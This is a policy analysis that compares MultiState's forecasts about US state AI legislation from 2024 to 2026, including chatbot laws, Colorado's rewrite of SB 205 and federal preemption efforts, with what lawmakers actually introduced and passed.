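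One argument for letting states regulate AI is that most of their laws put no mandates on private developers or deployers. By MultiState's count, this was true of 81% of the laws enacted in 2025, and many laws only applied existing criminal law to AI-generated images. When states regulated companies, they often chose similar rules. Nebraska, Maryland and Texas all limit the use of algorithms to deny healthcare. Several states require chatbots to be labeled as AI, so a company that always does this would meet much of what those laws require. States also acted because Congress had passed so little AI legislation. WYSU (2026) reported that even Republican state lawmakers faced pushback from the White House.

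Hayden objects to broad preemption that would cancel state protections, not to all preemption. He favors a federal law that lets states set stronger rules for children and consumers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* supports preemption only if a national framework replaces the state rules, and it also supports letting states keep their general child safety laws. The two sides are closer on child safety than on laws like SB 53, through which one state can affect how a company develops AI for the whole country.

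## What the recaps forecast and what happened

MultiState has been better at predicting which AI bills lawmakers would introduce than which would pass. It expected comprehensive bills in 2024, bills like Colorado's in 2025 and chatbot bills in 2026, and lawmakers introduced all three kinds. Most of the comprehensive bills failed, and Colorado has since replaced the one it passed.

The forecasts come from the recaps and from the newsletter issues around them. None gives a probability, and phrases such as "a handful" of states or "a major area of focus" are vague, so any score of their accuracy is rough.

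| Forecast | What lawmakers introduced | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: comprehensive bills in Connecticut, California, Colorado and New York | 15 comprehensive bills by early March | Colorado's SB 205, plus a lighter law in Utah |
| 2024: more deepfake laws | 297 deepfake bills by mid-May | States with sexual deepfake laws rose from 9 to 27 |
| 2025: Colorado-style bills in a dozen or more states | About a dozen broad bills | No algorithmic discrimination bill |
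| 2026: more bills, with chatbots in front | More than 1,500 AI bills, about 100 of them on chatbots | Chatbot laws in 14 states by July, but fewer AI laws overall than a year earlier |
| 2026: Colorado scales back SB 205 | A full rewrite, SB 189 | Signed in May 2026 |

### 2024: the right states, but not the right party

In November 2023, MultiState expected state legislatures to be "the primary battleground" for AI regulation in 2024 and beyond, despite President Biden's executive order. The forecast has been accurate. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 alone, while Congress had passed only narrow AI legislation by mid-2026.

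MultiState's *Balancing Act* (2024), published that January, was more specific. Connecticut Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, was planning a comprehensive bill, and MultiState expected a handful of other states, such as California, Colorado and New York, to try the same. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four states. MultiState thought Republicans were more likely to support narrow bills on specific problems or industries.

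Colorado enacted SB 205, originally modeled on Maroney's SB 2, though Governor Polis signed it "with reservations". SB 2 failed because a Democratic governor threatened to veto it, and California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Single-party control therefore reliably predicted where comprehensive bills would appear, but not whether they would become law.

The prediction about Republicans proved partly wrong within about two months, when Utah's Republican legislature sent the governor its AI Policy Act, which MultiState classed as comprehensive. The miss was only partial because the core of the act was disclosure rules, which *Balancing Act* had described as a narrow approach with a "light touch".

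MultiState also expected more deepfake laws, a safe prediction in an election year and after widely reported incidents in high schools. It said only that more states would probably join the nine that already had laws on sexual deepfakes. By mid-2024, it counted 27 such states. Laws on political deepfakes also spread, from five states in late 2023 to 31 by July 2026, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). MultiState had questioned in its 2023 recap whether these laws would survive a First Amendment challenge, and federal courts have since blocked California's and Hawaii's.

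MultiState's clearest prediction about the number of laws was that the May 2024 total would not grow significantly by the end of the year, but it did.

### 2025: a dozen broad bills and no broad law

After the November 2024 elections, MultiState anticipated "a wave of new legislation", and introductions rose sharply. In January 2025, MultiState wrote that many of the broadest bills would come from a group of lawmakers, from both parties and nearly every state, who had been joining regular video calls led by Maroney. Members planned to introduce bills built on the Colorado and Connecticut proposals in "at least a dozen or two states".

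The forecast was roughly right about introductions. MultiState later counted about a dozen bills that would have placed broad mandates on deployers, which is at the bottom of the predicted range. None of the bills on algorithmic discrimination became law:

- Virginia's bill came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it.
- Texas enacted TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, after removing many of its mandates on private companies or limiting them to public bodies. The law still prohibits using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) isn't enough to prove intent.
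- Connecticut's Senate passed a stripped-down version of Maroney's bill, which failed for a second year.
- Colorado delayed SB 205 from February to June 2026, after lawmakers couldn't agree on how to narrow it.

The Texas result is the most informative because MultiState had thought the draft by Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, would probably preview model legislation for a dozen states. Capriglione had presented it as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, but the legislature still removed much of what would have made it comparable to that law.

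In January, MultiState forecast introductions but not how many of these bills would pass. In *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation*, a post for the law firm Covington, Johnson called the likelihood of passage "unclear". By July, the law firm Debevoise reported in *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025) that every comprehensive state bill other than Colorado's had stalled, been vetoed or lost much of its content. Debevoise saw more momentum behind laws written for specific uses.

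In the spring, MultiState reported that even targeted bills on insurance, rent and employment were struggling, but by November states had enacted 15 narrow laws regulating AI deployers.

### Did the three phases hold?

In early 2024, Kramer theorized that state AI legislation was moving through three phases: study bills, narrow bills and comprehensive bills. States were then deep in the narrow phase and just entering the comprehensive one. According to MultiState, comprehensive bills, unlike narrow ones, try to anticipate problems and cover the AI system and its underlying model as well as the final use.

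The order has since reversed for consumer protection, where lawmakers are turning to narrower rules after several years of debate over sweeping bills, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026). The study phase has also continued. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, reports that Virginia followed its vetoed bill with a law ordering a study of independent organizations that could assess AI systems. Tennessee commissioned a study of chatbot regulation in the same session that it made some ways of training chatbots a felony.

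FPF found that in 2025 states extended rules on high-risk automated decisions by amending existing privacy laws or writing regulations under them. A list of new comprehensive AI bills would miss most of that activity.

The theory was more accurate on AI safety. SB 1047 was one of MultiState's original examples of a comprehensive bill, and its successor, SB 53, became law in California in 2025 without the liability provisions. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which also requires independent audits from 2028. All three laws regulate developers of the most advanced models and aim to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet, so they meet both parts of MultiState's definition. The third phase therefore began for a few large developers, but not for the many businesses that use AI.

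### The federal response

In the same account, MultiState suggested that if states enacted comprehensive frameworks, "it could spark a federal response", but didn't say what kind. The main federal response so far has been an effort to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress has not agreed on a national framework.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the federal budget bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) records broad opposition, including a letter from 260 state lawmakers and another from 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support for a five-year compromise because it might have invalidated her state's law against copying performers' voices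 and likenesses. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for her motion to remove the provision, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose federal broadband money. The order named Colorado's SB 205. MultiState pointed out that a president can't preempt state law without Congress.

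MultiState was right that broad state laws could draw a federal reaction. The order targeted Colorado's law, and an earlier draft criticized SB 53. But broad laws were only part of the cause. When the House proposed its moratorium, Colorado was the only state with a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, and the moratorium would also have covered many narrower laws. Its supporters objected to the whole patchwork of state rules.

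### 2026: more bills, but fewer laws by July

In January 2026, MultiState expected AI bill introductions to keep rising. It also expected chatbots, especially those for companionship and mental health, to be a major focus, with an emphasis on children's safety.

MultiState's newsletter archive listed no recap of 2026 as of 20 November, so the best evidence on introductions comes from other sources. Engine reported in June that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, at least 24% more than MultiState's total for all of 2025. That is all but one of the 46 states that held a regular session. Engine doesn't say whether it counted bills carried over from 2025, so some of the increase may not be new filings.

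Other sources point to an increase. The Future of Privacy Forum's policy director told the Associated Press that there were more bills than in 2025, in a story ABC News ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose list is narrower, had over 800 bills by 20 March, compared with just over 1,000 in all of 2025, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) found no sign in January that the executive order had discouraged filing.

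The chatbot forecast was accurate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills, and Engine found them in 34 states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products by July. Republicans controlled eight of these states and Democrats six. MultiState itself counted 12 states in late June, but that appears to include California and New York, which acted in 2025, which would leave about ten new ones. Brennen's wider category probably explains most of the difference.

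Like MultiState, New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, had predicted that companion chatbots would be prominent in 2026. The executive order then made the subject safer for states to regulate, because it exempted child safety laws from those it asked Congress to preempt. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits that exemption with clearing the way for both parties to act.

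Most of the new chatbot laws build on the ones that California and New York enacted in 2025. Some go much further. Oregon's law lets individuals sue, and Tennessee's carries damages of $150,000 and criminal penalties.

Chatbots still made up only about 7% of AI bills, and legislators were also active on subjects that the January forecast didn't mention. MultiState later counted over 100 bills related to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set an individual's price. By 1 July, states had enacted 28 laws on data centers, twice as many as on chatbots. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, called health care the most active area, but its tracker covers only general transparency laws, health care and employment, so chatbots could not have ranked first.

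The number of laws did not rise with the number of bills. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. This doesn't contradict MultiState, which had predicted only that more bills would be introduced.

The gap may have closed later in the year. By Brennen's count, states enacted 38 of the 159 laws of 2025 after 1 July, and they would need to enact 50 in the second half of 2026 to match 2025's total. California hadn't enacted any by July. Its legislature considered 96 AI bills and passed fewer than half of them. Newsom signed several in September, including one that requires human review before an employer fires someone on the basis of AI. New York's governor had until the end of the year to act on others.

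### How much federal pressure mattered

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that the federal threat to broadband money had led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* followed a Tennessee bill that covered both frontier models and companion chatbots. The bill's Republican sponsor promoted it to a Senate committee in March, then two weeks later supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed.

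By September, however, MultiState judged the federal threats ineffective, because the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and the administration had filed no lawsuits. But Engine reports that the Justice Department did join an existing suit against Colorado's law, which added to the pressure on the state to replace it.

Brennen found no simple pattern in which states had held back. About 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had enacted an AI law by July, and the amount of broadband money at stake didn't clearly separate the states that had enacted one from those that hadn't. But this comparison doesn't account for bills that were weakened before they passed. Tennessee counts as having enacted AI laws even though it dropped its frontier rules. The individual cases are better evidence, and they suggest that pressure changed what some Republican states passed more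 than whether they passed anything.

### Colorado's replacement law

MultiState's most successful forecast about passage came in November 2025, when it expected Colorado lawmakers to scale back SB 205 in the next session, before the law could take effect as written. This was a well-informed guess, since the governor wanted changes and the original sponsor had already proposed some.

Governor Polis convened a group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new version of the law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The group released its proposal in March 2026. Two months later the Senate passed a rewrite, SB 189, by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. A court had already paused enforcement of the old law, so it never took effect.

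SB 189 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk management programs and impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly about transparency. Developers must document their systems' training data and limitations. Deployers must tell people when automated technology plays a part in important decisions about them, in areas such as jobs, housing or healthcare. Anyone who receives an unfavorable decision is entitled to more information and a meaningful human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

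The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general published draft regulations in August. The law may not end the dispute with the federal government, because the Federal Trade Commission has objected that the changes don't go far enough.

Connecticut's third attempt ended similarly. SB 5, enacted in 2026, requires employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI, sets rules for chatbots and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. It leaves out the broad duties that Maroney's first bill placed on developers and deployers. MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* treats both states as part of a wider slowdown in comprehensive regulation, which it attributes to White House pressure and legal challenges.

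### Forecasts for 2027

MultiState expects state regulation to regain strength in 2027. Democrats flipped more than 500 legislative seats in November 2026 and gained six new trifectas. MultiState thinks this will lead to stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland, while Republicans may pursue child protection bills. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that a trade association for technology companies also expects continued activity.

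The safety forecast could more easily prove wrong than most of the earlier ones, because it names five states and is about the laws they will pass. Texas lawmakers had already filed over 30 AI bills by 20 November for a session that opens on 12 January.
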